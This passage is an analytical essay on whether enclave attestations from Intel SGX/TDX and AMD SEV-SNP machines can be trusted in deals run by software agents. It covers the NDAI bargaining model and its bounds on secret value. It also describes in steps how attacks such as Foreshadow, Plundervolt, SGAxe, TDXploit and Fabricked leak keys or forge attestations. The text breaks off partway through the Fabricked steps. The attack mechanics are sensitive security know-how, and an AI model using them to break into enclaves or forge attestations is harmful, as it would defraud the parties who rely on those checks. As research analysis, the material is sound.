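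Some of this has changed. Both systems used EPID. Under the certificate scheme that replaced it, an operating system can restore a machine's status by installing a microcode fix, without waiting for a BIOS update. SGX.Fail expected PowerDVD to keep trusting unpatched machines, because its users could hardly be made to update. Secret now admits machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud without individual approval, but other machines must be whitelisted or approved by a vote. Researchers had already used a forged attestation to obtain the seed of Secret's test network in 2025.

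### Enclaves in the hands of people who want to open them

The vendors can reply that in both cases the enclaves ran on machines controlled by people with a motive to break into them. Film pirates own PCs, and anyone who wanted to spy on other people's finances could register a machine with Secret. On this argument, the two failures show that the host must be chosen carefully, but they don't discredit enclaves in general. SGX.Fail lends this some support, reporting that customers who ran Secret's software on rented cloud machines could not have carried out the attack, although the cloud company's administrators plausibly could.

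Foreshadow and ÆPIC Leak weaken the reply, because they work through software and Intel's exclusion of interposers does not cover them. SGX was designed to withstand a hostile operating system, so it was meant to stop an owner who attacks the enclave through software. Intel accepted that both attacks exploited flaws and issued fixes. The sceptics therefore seem right that the buyer should not treat an enclave on the seller's machine as secure, even if the seller never opens the case.

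### Whether a breakable enclave proves nothing

It does not follow that the attestation proves nothing. For that to be true, a seller with low revenue would have to be as likely to present a favourable attestation as a seller with high revenue. Suppose that every seller with high revenue presents a genuine attestation, and that half of those with low revenue would forge one. The buyer started with a 60% chance that revenue was high. After seeing the attestation, the buyer should put the chance at

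0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%

The chance stays at 60% only if every seller with low revenue would forge.

The sceptics therefore need a further premise, that forging is likely and costs little relative to what the deal offers. defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023) concludes that enclaves are not mature enough for security-critical applications. But it grants that an enclave is still useful when finding and exploiting a flaw would cost more than the attacker could gain. Its standard for placing much trust in any enclave is that researchers find flaws that break attestation no more than about once every three years. It lists three such attacks on SGX between 2018 and 2022.

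In the sale of the company, the premise is fairly plausible. Equipment for an interposer attack costs under $1,000, which is very little compared with $4m, and in September 2022 a seller could have carried out an attack using only an affected computer and published code. Expertise is harder to get. According to SGX.Fail, any motivated security expert would eventually have extracted Secret's seed, but few people who sell companies are security experts, so most would have to hire one, who would then know about the fraud. The premise is much less plausible for a supplier that wants to overstate its stock to win a single $500 order, unless it can use the same stolen key on thousands of orders.

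The two cases are also a little less damaging to negotiators than they first appear, because of timing. Both systems used enclaves to keep secrets, and a secret can be worth stealing years later. An operator who registered with Secret in September 2022 could wait for a better attack or learn to use the existing one. But a seller who wants to lie about revenue needs a working forgery before the sale closes, so an attack published the following year would come too late.

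SGX.fail says that projects need not avoid SGX, but should use it to make attacks harder and have other defences as well. Secret's funds were safe because its validators agreed on the ledger by a separate method backed by deposits, but its users' privacy depended on SGX alone. The buyer of the company could similarly hold back part of the price until they have seen the real books.

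## The view that enclaves protect secrets and claims up to a certain value

A third view is that an enclave is good enough to protect secrets and claims up to a certain value. People who hold this view accept that whoever runs the machine can probably break in, and ask whether doing so would be profitable. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) found very little research to support blockchain designers' long-held assumption that attacking enclaves on a large scale would cost too much.

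In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on the value of a secret that an enclave can protect, and estimated it at about $1bn. They studied the sale of an invention, where the danger is theft rather than a false claim.

### The inventor's problem

An inventor who wants funding has to show the investor the idea, but the investor can then use it without paying. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor can find out about the misuse and prove it in court.

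Suppose an invention would be worth $10m with an investor's backing, and the inventor could earn $4m from it without the investor. If the inventor explains it, the investor can use it and pay nothing. So the inventor keeps quiet and earns $4m, the investor earns nothing, and the extra $6m from working together is lost.

In NDAI, each side delegates to a software agent, and both agents run inside an enclave:

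1. The inventor's agent receives the invention, and the investor's agent receives a budget.
2. The investor's agent examines the invention, and the two agents bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor in one transaction.
4. If either refuses, or time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

The deletion makes it safe to show the invention before any deal exists. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, model this with game theory, imagining a pill that makes a buyer forget whatever they looked at and declined to buy. Software can do what the pill does, but it could also keep a hidden copy, so Schlegel and Sun rely on an enclave to enforce the forgetting. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), other researchers tested language models as the agents.

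The revenue program in the company sale, by contrast, reports one agreed fact, and the buyer's agent never sees the books. Stephenson and colleagues considered similar designs, which use cryptographic proofs of single properties, and found them too narrow for inventions. A buyer who wants a forklift might ask for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and receive an elephant, a mismatch that an agent able to inspect the whole product would catch.

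### The price and Theorem 1

To predict the price, Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model in which the two sides choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Here that means dividing the extra $6m equally. The inventor gets $4m + $3m = $7m, and the investor keeps $3m. In general, if the inventor could realise a fraction α of the value alone, the inventor's share is

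θ = (1 + α) / 2

which is 70% when α is 0.4.

Theorem 1 covers agents that faithfully pursue their owners' interests and a secret whose value ω is within the limit that the enclaves can protect. In the only equilibrium, the inventor discloses everything and the investor pays θω, and both do better than they would without the enclave. Above the limit, the inventor discloses only a part whose value equals the limit. Partial disclosure might work for a portfolio of twenty drug candidates, but it is hard to see how it would work for a single formula.

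Real agents make mistakes, so the model also adds random error to the payment the investor's agent offers. The inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low, and the budget caps any overpayment. With these safeguards, the investor still profits on average even if the agent's error can be as large as twice the highest price it should ever pay, provided the inventor's share is below 6/11, or about 55%. Stephenson and colleagues call this surprisingly robust, but the range is narrow because the inventor's share is always above half. In the example, the share is 70%, so an agent with errors that large would lose the investor money.

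### Deriving the limit

In the design by Stephenson and colleagues, the inventor splits the secret into encrypted shares and gives one to each of several providers, who hold them in separate enclaves. Any k shares are enough to reconstruct the secret, and fewer than k reveal nothing, so k providers would have to collude to steal it.

Let p be the chance that an outsider detects any one provider's breach, and C the penalty that each colluder pays if the group is caught. If detections are independent, the chance that all k breaches go unnoticed is (1−p)^k, so the chance that the group is caught is

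p_k = 1 − (1−p)^k

Colluders who escape share the secret's value equally, so each expects to gain (1−p_k) × ω/k. Each also expects to lose p_k × C. Collusion doesn't pay if

(1−p_k) × ω/k ≤ p_k × C

Multiplying both sides by k, dividing by 1−p_k and substituting for p_k gives the limit:

ω ≤ k(1−(1−p)^k)C / (1−p)^k

The inequality printed just before this result in NDAI has p^k (p to the power k) where p_k belongs. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the final formula follows from the inequality with p_k but not from the printed one. p^k would be the chance that all the colluders are caught separately, which would fall as the group grew. With the figures that Stephenson and colleagues use later, that chance would be one in eight million, and the limit would be about $2,800. An appendix has a similar slip, with p_k in place of 1−p_k, but also ends with the right formula.

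The formula doesn't include the difficulty of breaking the enclave. The providers can break in whenever they like, at no cost, and only the fear of being caught stops them. A new attack such as TEE.fail therefore leaves the limit unchanged, unless it lets someone other than the providers access the shares or makes a breach harder to detect.

### The $1bn estimate

For their estimate, Stephenson and colleagues assume five cloud providers, any three of whom can reconstruct the secret, and set p at 0.005. They also assume that large conspiracies are easier to spot than independent detection implies, because more people can leak. They model this by raising k to an exponent of 2, so the chance of catching three colluders is

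1 − 0.995^9 = 4.41%

instead of 1 − 0.995^3 = 1.49%. The limit is then about 0.138 × C.

For C, they assume future annual revenue of $15bn for cloud enclave services, a profit margin of 25% and a discount rate of 10%. That values the whole business at $15bn × 0.25 / 0.10 = $37.5bn, or $7.5bn for each of the five providers. They also assume that a provider caught stealing would lose its full $7.5bn. The limit is then about $1.03bn.

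They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and small changes to them matter a great deal:

| Assumptions | Largest secret within the limit |
| --- | --- |
| Three colluders, exponent of 2, C = $7.5bn (the NDAI estimate) | $1.03bn |
| The same, but with independent detection | $341m |
| The same, but all three breaches are detected together or not at all | $113m |
| One provider, C = $7.5bn | $38m |
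| One host with $1m to lose | $5,000 |

When p is small, the limit is roughly pC multiplied by a factor that depends on the conspiracy. The factor is 1 for one provider, 9 for three with independent detection, and 27 with the exponent of 2. Most of the $1bn therefore comes from splitting the secret and from an exponent that Stephenson and colleagues chose for illustration. Many real systems use a single enclave, which would give an inventor a limit of only about pC.

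In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the developer at Ritual recalls being asked whether a decentralised network of enclaves could be trusted with a billion dollars, and answering, "No, but I believe we can get there."

### The chance of detection

Stephenson and colleagues argue that the chance of detection, p, is above zero because a breach may trigger logs or leave traces in the processor's microcode, but they give no source for the figure of 0.5%. The limit is almost proportional to p, falling to about $100m if p is 0.05% and rising to about $13bn if p is 5%.

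The record of actual attacks gives this argument little support. Van Bulck and colleagues say that a victim of Foreshadow probably could not detect it, since it leaves no traces in typical log files and an attacker who controls the operating system can probably alter the logs. According to the TEE.fail researchers, a malicious BuilderNet operator could have traded ahead of its users undetected.

People may be more likely than logs to reveal an attack. The Ritual developer calls an interposer attack inside a large cloud company's data centre "loud" because someone has to get equipment past guards, install it on a running machine and retrieve the data, and several people will know. For such a company, 0.5% may well be too low, though it is probably too high for a host who owns one server and works alone.

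Some attacks are also harder to detect than an interposer. The developer mentions a single insider who tampers with firmware, and national security letters, which are US government demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A provider that hands over data under a legal order isn't weighing a share of ω against C, so the model does not apply to it. If three of the five providers are subject to the same government's orders, splitting the secret among them may not protect it from that government.

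### Whether the breaches are independent

Splitting a secret among providers works best if their chips have different weaknesses. TEE.fail describes one inexpensive interposer setup that extracted keys from both Intel and AMD machines. With a forged TDX attestation, the attackers could also pass off Nvidia's attestation for a graphics processor in another computer as their own. Buying from three manufacturers therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

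A shared weakness does not by itself make three cloud companies conspire, but it does affect their chance of being caught, because a method that leaves no trace on one machine will probably leave none on the others. The extra breaches then add little to that chance, as in the third row of the table. Conspirators can still betray one another, so the truth for large companies is probably somewhere above that row.

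The greater danger is an outsider with a software attack that works on every provider's machines. The outsider could collect three shares without any provider's help, and would not have a $7.5bn business to lose. NDAI does not include this attacker in its model.

### The penalty

The $15bn behind C comes from a market forecast by Grand View Research. The listing for Grand View Research's *Confidential Computing Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* puts the market at $5.46bn in 2023, growing 64.1% a year from 2024 to 2030. Zekond's *Confidential Computing Market Executive Summary and Trends Analysis 2030* reports the resulting forecast as $153.8bn by 2030, about ten times the $15bn in NDAI.

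Other forecasts for 2032 vary widely. 360iResearch's *Confidential Computing Market* gives $16bn and ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Market Size by Component Type* (2025) gives $162bn, while Attoresi, in *Confidential computing*, a briefing for the EU's data protection supervisor, quotes $350bn. Under the NDAI method, these would put the limit between $1.1bn and $24bn. This range comes entirely from the sales forecasts, since the enclaves are the same in each case. Some of the forecasts also include hardware and software, whose revenue a cloud company would not lose if customers abandoned its service.

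Dividing the total equally among five providers is also a problem because some have much less to lose than others and would be easier to recruit. C deters a provider only if the victim can find out which provider was responsible. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach argue that location evidence would make the provider accountable, and Stephenson and colleagues also recommend such evidence. Without it, the penalty for an anonymous host may be close to zero.

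### From $1bn to $1 trillion

Eight months after NDAI, its lead author helped produce a much higher figure in *TEE-BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025). *TEE-BFT* assumes outright that physical access is enough to extract an enclave's secrets, and it uses the same type of bound, but it adds that thieves can often take only part of what a system protects. For example, providers who could read a stock exchange's private orders would profit from the trades made before anyone noticed, not from the value of every share on the exchange. If thieves can capture a fraction β, the safe total is the old limit divided by β.

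They again assume three colluders. They set the chance of detection at 15%, the penalty at $135bn each and β at 6%:

(3 / 0.06) × (0.15 / 0.85) × $135bn = $1.19 trillion

The colluders' prize would be 6% of that, or about $71bn, compared with $1.03bn in NDAI. The penalty would be 18 times as large as before, because it is a 7.5% fall in the share price of a $1.8 trillion company. The odds of detection would be nearly four times as large.

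The 15% comes from a 1991 study of price-fixing cartels, which estimated that a cartel has a 13% to 17% chance of being caught each year. Cartels are at least real conspiracies among companies, so this is better than a number with no source. But Shamis and colleagues combine this yearly chance with the 6%, which is roughly one month's trading on the US stock market. Spread evenly over the year, 15% becomes about 1.3% a month, and the safe total falls from $1.19 trillion to about $92bn. They suggest that physical traces could make a breach easier to catch than a cartel, which would raise the safe total again by an unknown amount.

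The paper also proves that colluders would pick the providers with the least to lose, but then assigns all three colluders the penalty of a top company. Elsewhere it assumes that the second-largest provider has half as much to lose as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. On that assumption, the member with the most to lose in the cheapest group risks $45bn, and the safe total falls by two thirds. With both changes, the safe total is about $31bn.

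### Collateral in place of a forecast

A provider could instead deposit money that it would forfeit if caught, so nobody has to guess C. *CrudiTEE* (2024) proposes this for enclaves that hold the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The provider deposits collateral equal to the full value of the wallets, and outsiders who extract a key can claim a bounty instead of stealing the funds. The interest lost on the collateral is part of the cost of the service.

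This suits cryptocurrency because the owner can see when money is gone, whereas an invention can be copied without anyone noticing. If a single provider deposits exactly the secret's value, ω, the NDAI inequality becomes (1−p)ω ≤ pω, which holds only if the chance of detection, p, is at least 50%. If that chance is 0.5%, the provider would have to deposit 199 times the value of the secret.

### Theft by a provider and forgery by a party to the deal

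The seller's books and the buyer's top price in the company sale are both secrets of the kind that NDAI is about. If a large cloud company hosts the revenue program and a competitor would pay $2m for the books, the $38m limit leaves a wide margin, even if the estimate of p or C is several times too high. But a buyer who entrusts the top price to an enclave on the seller's own machine relies on a host with perhaps $1m to lose, and knowing that price could easily be worth more than $5,000 to the seller.

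The buyer's main worry, though, is that the seller will forge the verdict and collect up to $4m too much. Although $4m is less than $38m, the $38m limit doesn't cover this risk, because it applies to a cloud company that would risk its enclave business to steal a secret. The seller may have no enclave business to lose. The seller also needs only one attestation key, rather than shares from three providers, and that key can come from a server that none of the providers has ever owned, unless the buyer also demands location evidence.

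NDAI rules out false claims by assuming that an inventor whose idea is worth ω can disclose less than ω but never more, on the grounds that nobody can reveal more valuable information than they have. This is reasonable for an invention that the investor's agent can test, but not for revenue, because a seller can hand over books that show twice the real sales. Even for an invention, the assumption holds only if the investor's agent actually ran. If the inventor hosts the enclave and forges its attestation, no agent may have examined anything. Whether the inventor would do this depends on the inventor's own gain, costs and risk of punishment, not the cloud company's.

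## Software attacks on Intel SGX and TDX, and which of them forged attestations

The three views differ first on whether anyone can forge an attestation without touching the hardware. If forging always took an interposer, the buyer of the company would need only a host that keeps strangers away from its servers, but that helps much less if software is enough. Software was enough on SGX, where researchers used it to extract attestation keys at least four times between 2018 and 2022. Nobody seems to have published a software-only forgery on TDX, although Google engineers found a flaw in 2025 that came fairly close to allowing one.

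### Foreshadow

While a modern processor is still checking whether a program may read an address, it already runs the next instructions on the value it finds there. This is called speculative execution. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but whatever those instructions fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. A program can detect what is in the cache by timing its own reads.

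Meltdown, an earlier attack, used this to read the operating system's memory. It failed against SGX because the processor answers an outside request for enclave memory with a dummy value, so the speculative instructions never received the secret. In *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) explain how they got past the dummy value. They relied on the first-level cache, the one closest to the processor's core, which holds enclave data unencrypted:

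1. The attacker gets the enclave's data into the first-level cache. SGX leaves the operating system to move enclave pages in and out of memory, and when a page comes back, the processor decrypts it into this cache. The enclave does not have to run at all.
2. The attacker marks the page as absent in the table that translates memory addresses, and then tries to read it. The processor notices the absence before it reaches the check that would supply the dummy value. It will report an error, but in the meantime it passes on whatever the first-level cache holds for that address.
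3. Speculative instructions use the secret byte to pick one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory and read from it, which puts that place in the cache.
4. After the error, the attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. The fast one gives the value of the byte.

The basic attack needs no administrator rights, so another customer on the same cloud machine could in principle have used it. An attacker who controls the operating system can copy an enclave's entire memory at any moment, even if the enclave's program has no bugs. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) describes a related technique that also extracted attestation keys from Intel's enclaves, but the technique works only if the enclave's code contains certain patterns of instructions, which a developer could try to remove.

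The team then attacked Intel's own enclaves, which experts had written and which erased sensitive data as soon as possible. But the Quoting Enclave kept its attestation key on disk, encrypted under a sealing key that the processor derives for the enclave. The team read the sealing key out of the enclave and used it to decrypt the attestation key. They could then sign an attestation for any measurement, and Intel's attestation service approved the results.

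Foreshadow also allowed a form of altered execution, because an attacker with an enclave's sealing key can change its stored data and re-encrypt it, and the enclave can't detect the change. If the revenue program saved its totals between sessions, the seller could have edited them.

The fix required new microcode and changes to operating systems and hypervisors, and Intel later revoked the stolen keys. Two academic groups had found the flaw independently. According to Van Bulck and colleagues, one told Intel on January 3, 2018 and the other on January 23, and the public learned of it that August. So someone less scrupulous could also have found it and, until August, signed attestations that passed all five of the buyer's checks.

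### Why one stolen key was enough under EPID

Intel's machines still used EPID, whose group signatures could hide which machine had signed. This made sense for people who did not want every video service to recognise their computer, but it was much worse for the buyer of a company, because the buyer already knows who the seller is and gains nothing from keeping the seller's machine anonymous.

A dishonest seller did not have to compromise their own machine, because a key from any compromised computer would work and the buyer could not tell that it came from a different one. Van Bulck and colleagues noted that one key could also sign attestations for any number of fake enclaves at once, until Intel revoked it. If the same key had supported claims in fifty company sales, the buyers could not have discovered this by comparing attestations.

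A buyer who found after the fraud that the real revenue was too low could not use the signature to trace the broken machine, let alone its owner. In the NDAI model, this lowers both the chance of detection and the penalty.

Under the newer certificate scheme, a stolen key still produces valid signatures, but buyers who keep and compare records can notice that they have all dealt with the same chip. They can use the chip's identifier to trace a person only if somebody knows who owns the chip.

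### Plundervolt

The next attack, *Plundervolt*, corrupted an enclave's computations instead of reading its memory. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues reported it to Intel in June 2019. Processors save power by running at a lower voltage when they can, and Intel's Core processors had an undocumented control that let the operating system lower the voltage further. The researchers lowered it until the processor got some multiplications wrong but kept running. Memory encryption is no defence because the error happens inside the processor, which then encrypts and stores the wrong result like any other.

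Wrong results can reveal cryptographic keys. An RSA public key contains a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and anyone who finds the primes has the private key. To save time, many programs compute an RSA signature in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and then combine them. Suppose only the half for p goes wrong. The faulty signature y′ then agrees with the correct signature y modulo q, but not modulo p. So q divides y − y′ and p does not, which gives

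q = gcd(y − y′, n)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. A variant of the method needs only the faulty signature. With it, the team recovered a full 2048-bit key from one wrong result.

AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, scrambles each block in ten rounds when the key is 128 bits long. A single wrong bit in the eighth round spreads through the last two rounds in a way that depends on the key. By comparing a correct and a faulty encryption of the same data, the team cut the search from 2^128 possible keys to about 2^32 (roughly four billion) trial encryptions. The attack took a couple of minutes.

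Plundervolt did not break attestation. It caused errors in the instructions that derive SGX's keys and authenticate its internal reports, but a wrong key only makes attestation fail and does not help an attacker forge one. The paper leaves open whether such errors might reveal something about the processor's permanent secrets. defuse.ca speculates that a well-engineered version could plausibly have broken attestation, since attestation relies on similar cryptography.

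The attack could still do serious harm to a negotiating program. In one series of tests, the team multiplied 2,883,520 by 8, and the processor sometimes returned 6,290,944 or, more rarely, 1,099,803,131,392 instead of 23,068,160. If these were units sold and a price in dollars, the revenue program would have calculated $1.1 trillion instead of $23m. The agreed program outputs only whether revenue is above the set level, so the buyer would not see the implausible total and would receive a favourable verdict with an authentic attestation.

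The seller can't choose the error, and too low a voltage crashes the machine, but they can keep rerunning the program until the verdict is favourable.

Programs multiply to work out where a list entry is stored, so a faulty multiplication can also make a program with no bugs read from the wrong place. In one experiment, an enclave that should have consulted its own list of approved software authors instead read an entry that the attackers had placed outside the enclave, and so approved the attackers. In the same way, a revenue program that looks up a bank's public key might accept the seller's key instead. However, the experiment needed a list of about 530,000 entries, so most negotiating programs would probably be safe from this version of the attack.

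The buyer can ask for a program that computes the total twice, checks each multiplication with a division and rejects absurd results. Murdock and colleagues warn that this takes time and that somebody has to examine each multiplication separately. They counted 203 in the trusted part of one Microsoft enclave toolkit.

Intel fixed this with a BIOS update that disables the voltage control and microcode that includes the control's state in the attestation. Machines with the control still enabled get the status "configuration needed", and the buyer can reject them. The fix does not stop someone with physical access, because the link between the processor and its voltage regulator appears to have no authentication. Other researchers later lowered the voltage through the hardware.

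### CacheOut and SGAxe

By 2020 Intel had fixed Foreshadow and several related leaks. One fix had operating systems overwrite processor buffers where other programs' data lingered. *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could push a victim's data out of the first-level cache into one of these buffers after the operating system had cleared it, and read the data there.

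In a follow-up called SGAxe, the same team used this on the Quoting Enclave. By their account, quoted in The Hacker News (2020), they recovered the enclave's sealing keys and decrypted its stored data to get the machine's EPID attestation keys. Foreshadow had taken the same route two years earlier. This time the machine had every update and Intel gave it trusted status. A buyer who insisted on trusted status would have rejected the old processor in the PowerDVD case but accepted this one.

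The team also set up a Twitter account that signed attestations for anyone who sent a request. The account was partly a joke, but it weakens the argument that most sellers would have to hire an expert, because a seller who can get signatures from a public account needs neither expertise nor an SGX machine.

Intel again had to issue new microcode, which reached users through BIOS updates. Intel also replaced all earlier attestation keys. The team thought it very unlikely that a victim could detect the attack from ordinary logs, and advised people to be wary of suspicious attestations even if they were valid. That advice is hard for the buyer to follow, because a forged attestation may not look suspicious. In 2022, ÆPIC Leak again exposed SGX attestation keys, also on machines with trusted status.

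### Watching a TDX machine one instruction at a time

TDX runs on newer server processors, but an SGX enclave, the Quoting Enclave, still signs its attestations. A software attacker therefore has two ways to forge one. They could extract the Quoting Enclave's signing key, as before, or they could interfere with the TDX module so that the Quoting Enclave signs a false report. The TDX module is the Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines and reports their measurements. Most published software attacks on TDX attempt neither and instead target secrets inside the customer's virtual machine.

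Many of these attacks rely on single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the virtual machine after every instruction. The host can't read the encrypted memory, but it can follow the program's path, which sometimes depends on a secret. Intel expected this and built a countermeasure into TDX. If the virtual machine stops suspiciously soon after it starts, the TDX module runs it for a random number of additional instructions to keep the host from counting them.

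*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) found two ways around the countermeasure. The first is to slow the processor down. The module measures time with a clock that runs at a constant rate, so if the host slows the processor enough, a single instruction takes so long that the module does not detect the attack. The second, StumbleStepping, counts the traces that the countermeasure leaves in the cache. The team used these techniques to recover private signing keys from two widely used cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and wolfSSL. The attacker needs full control of the host's software but no physical access.

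Intel replied to *TDXDown* (2024) that the attacks exploit weaknesses that already existed in the cryptographic software. It fixed one of the two techniques in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module and left the other, StumbleStepping, to software developers. Both affected cryptographic libraries released fixes.

Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues soon defeated the Intel fix in *TDXploit*, published in August 2025. They used a second virtual machine under their control to work out the countermeasure's internal state. This let them predict its behavior and single-step with more than 99.99% accuracy, which is better than attackers manage without the countermeasure. They recovered an AES key after watching 8,986 encryptions, and the secret used to generate one-time login codes after watching a single use.

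Neither team forged an attestation, because the keys they stole belonged to programs inside the virtual machine, not to the Quoting Enclave. The buyer can still rely on a verdict that the attestation covers. But if the buyer's agent trusts a connection because the enclave holds the connection's private key, the host might steal that key and impersonate the enclave, as in the relay attack on attested TLS.

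The buyer's own secrets are at greater risk. *TDXRay* (2026) presents tools for measuring what a host can infer from a TDX machine's memory accesses and timing, and demonstrates them on unmodified software. Intel replies in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent such leaks by following its guidance. In practice, this means writing programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets, which is reasonable to ask of a cryptographic library that thousands of companies use but much harder for a negotiating agent whose next step may depend on the buyer's top price. *TDXRay* also notes that developers have lacked practical tools even to assess the problem.

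### A flaw that took effect after attestation

The most serious recent result came from Google engineers who reviewed TDX with Intel's help in 2025. Version 1.5 of the module lets a cloud company move a confidential virtual machine to another server, for example to repair the first one. This and a second feature added about 35,000 lines of code. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, found that a hostile host could take over the virtual machine during the move:

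1. The TDX module on the receiving server loads the virtual machine's settings in stages and confirms that debugging is off.
2. The host interrupts the loading and calls a different setup function. This turns debugging on, then meets an error and stops without undoing the change.
3. The module resumes loading and does not check the setting again.

The host can read and change everything in a virtual machine that has debugging on. The attestation was true when the hardware signed it, but if the buyer checked it beforehand and then sent a top price, the host could read that price. The seller would need only one server, because the attack also works with the same machine as both origin and destination.

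Under the classification used so far, this attack is both a leak and a way to alter execution. A new attestation should reveal it, since the attestation includes the debugging setting. However, Swidowski and colleagues say that an attacker could use the decrypted contents to build another virtual machine. If that machine had altered contents but kept the original measurement, with debugging off, genuine hardware would sign a false claim, which would be equivalent to a forgery. They demonstrated the attack only as far as extracting the key that decrypts the virtual machine during migration.

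The buyer can easily defend against this by accepting only attestations that show migration disabled. Intel released fixes between September and December 2025 and disclosed the flaw in February 2026. Google found no sign that anyone had used it against its customers.

Intel (2026) rates the migration flaw 7.9 out of 10, while CacheOut scored 6.5 on the same kind of scale. Yet CacheOut led to forged attestations, and no one has demonstrated that the migration flaw did. Severity scores measure harm to the affected system, so they are a poor guide for a remote party who has only a signature to check.

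Other findings suggest that the module will need more repairs. SecurityWeek reported that an earlier Google review found a flaw, rated 9.3 by Intel, that could have let an attacker run code in a privileged component and compromise TDX's integrity. That attacker might have been able to falsify the reports that the Quoting Enclave signs. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed an authentication flaw that its employees had found in module versions up to 1.5.28, including the versions that fixed the migration flaw. The advisory mentions stolen data and extra privileges but not forged attestations. On the same day, Intel (2026) corrected the library that verifiers use to check TDX attestations, which could return too little detail about a machine's security, so buyers also have software to update.

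| Attack | Access needed | Kind of failure | Exposed an attestation key? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SgxPectre (2018) | Software on the machine | Leak, leading to forgery | Yes |
| Foreshadow (2018) | An ordinary program; more reliable with control of the operating system | Leak, leading to forgery | Yes |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Control of the operating system | Leak and altered execution | No |
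| SGAxe (2020) | Software on the machine | Leak, leading to forgery | Yes |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Administrator's control of the machine | Leak, leading to forgery | Yes |
| TDXdown, TDXploit and TDXRay (2024–2026) | Control of the host's software | Leak | No |
| TDX migration flaw (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Leak and altered execution | No |

### The record and the three views

Foreshadow suggests that an attestation can be forged even when the host is trustworthy. On an affected machine, a dishonest seller could perhaps have rented space from an honest cloud company and stolen the attestation key as an ordinary customer. Location evidence would not have exposed the forgery, because the key would have come from a machine that the cloud company owned and endorsed. TDX has a better record. Software attacks on it have leaked secrets, but TEE.fail needed an interposer to forge its attestations.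 A buyer who receives a verdict from a TDX machine in a reputable data centre, with migration disabled, therefore has fairly good evidence that the verdict is genuine, but should be more careful about sending that machine a top price, which a software attack might leak.

SGAxe is another case, besides ÆPIC Leak, of a forgery from a machine with trusted status, which supports the sceptics. The lack of known software forgeries against TDX is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2025 review left out the Quoting Enclave, where the earlier attackers found their keys. Still, sceptics who want to dismiss TDX attestations from the seller's own machine currently have to rely on attacks that use hardware.

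The value up to which someone can trust an enclave changes over time. A software attack costs little to repeat once someone has published it, but it is useless after cloud companies install the fix and verifiers reject machines without it. An SGX attestation from July 2018 gave very little assurance about a seller who knew about Foreshadow, however large the host's business was.

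## Software attacks on AMD SEV-SNP that forged attestation reports

AMD's recent record is worse. In 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich published four software-only attacks on SEV-SNP, and three of them made genuine hardware sign a false attestation. A small separate processor called the Secure Processor signs AMD's attestations, and in these attacks the host changes what it reads before it signs. The attestation key stays in the Secure Processor, whereas the attackers of SGX stole it. The attacks also don't need the seed from which AMD chips derive their keys, which other researchers have extracted.

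### Where the measurement is kept

The Secure Processor runs firmware that AMD writes and signs. It starts before the chip's main cores and has more privileges than anything else on the chip. The hypervisor runs on the main cores and has to send the Secure Processor a command to start a confidential virtual machine or to get an attestation for one.

The Secure Processor stores each virtual machine's measurement in a page of ordinary memory called the guest context page, along with settings such as whether debugging is on. When the program inside later requests an attestation, the Secure Processor copies the stored measurement into the attestation and signs it, without measuring the program again.

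Anyone who can change the context page can choose the measurement that the hardware signs. The page is encrypted under a key that changes at each boot, so the host can't read it. But the encryption is deterministic and does not detect alterations. If the host places the context pages of two virtual machines at the same address, one after the other, it can copy the encrypted measurement from the first and paste it into the second without decrypting it.

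Only AMD's Reverse Map Table, the same table of page owners that provides freshness, stops the host from writing to the context page. The table is itself in ordinary memory, so it needs entries that protect its own pages, and until those entries exist the hypervisor can write anything there. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) called this a Catch-22 in *RMPocalypse*. AMD's solution is to have the Secure Processor write the first entries. Their attack exploited a flaw in that step, and in 2026 the ETH Zurich researchers published two more ways to corrupt the table during start-up.

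### How a host can misdirect memory traffic

AMD builds a server processor from several smaller chips in one package and connects them with an internal network called Infinity Fabric. Each read or write carries a physical address, which may belong to memory or to a device such as a graphics card. Software controls devices by reading and writing at the addresses set aside for them. The network routes each request by looking up its address in lists of ranges.

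The right ranges depend on the motherboard and what is plugged into it, so AMD leaves part of the setup to the motherboard manufacturer's boot firmware (the BIOS or UEFI). The Secure Processor sets the ranges for memory before the main cores start, and the boot firmware can't change them. The boot firmware sets the ranges for devices and should then have the Secure Processor lock them. Because AMD does not trust the boot firmware, the Secure Processor checks the configuration before SEV-SNP starts. Intel instead supplies signed software for this kind of setup.

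Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that AMD's arrangement fails when a memory range and a device range overlap. For an address in both ranges, requests from the main cores still go to memory, but the network sends the Secure Processor's requests to the device. A host that can't change the memory ranges can therefore still divert the Secure Processor's traffic by assigning the same addresses to a device. The team could not determine whether this is a hardware fault or a deliberate design, though comments in AMD's published code suggest that requests to overlapping addresses should go to memory.

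### Fabricked

Fabricked, which the team disclosed in April 2026, uses this to stop the Secure Processor from protecting the ownership table:

1. The host installs modified boot firmware that leaves the device ranges unlocked. The Secure Processor does not check for the lock.
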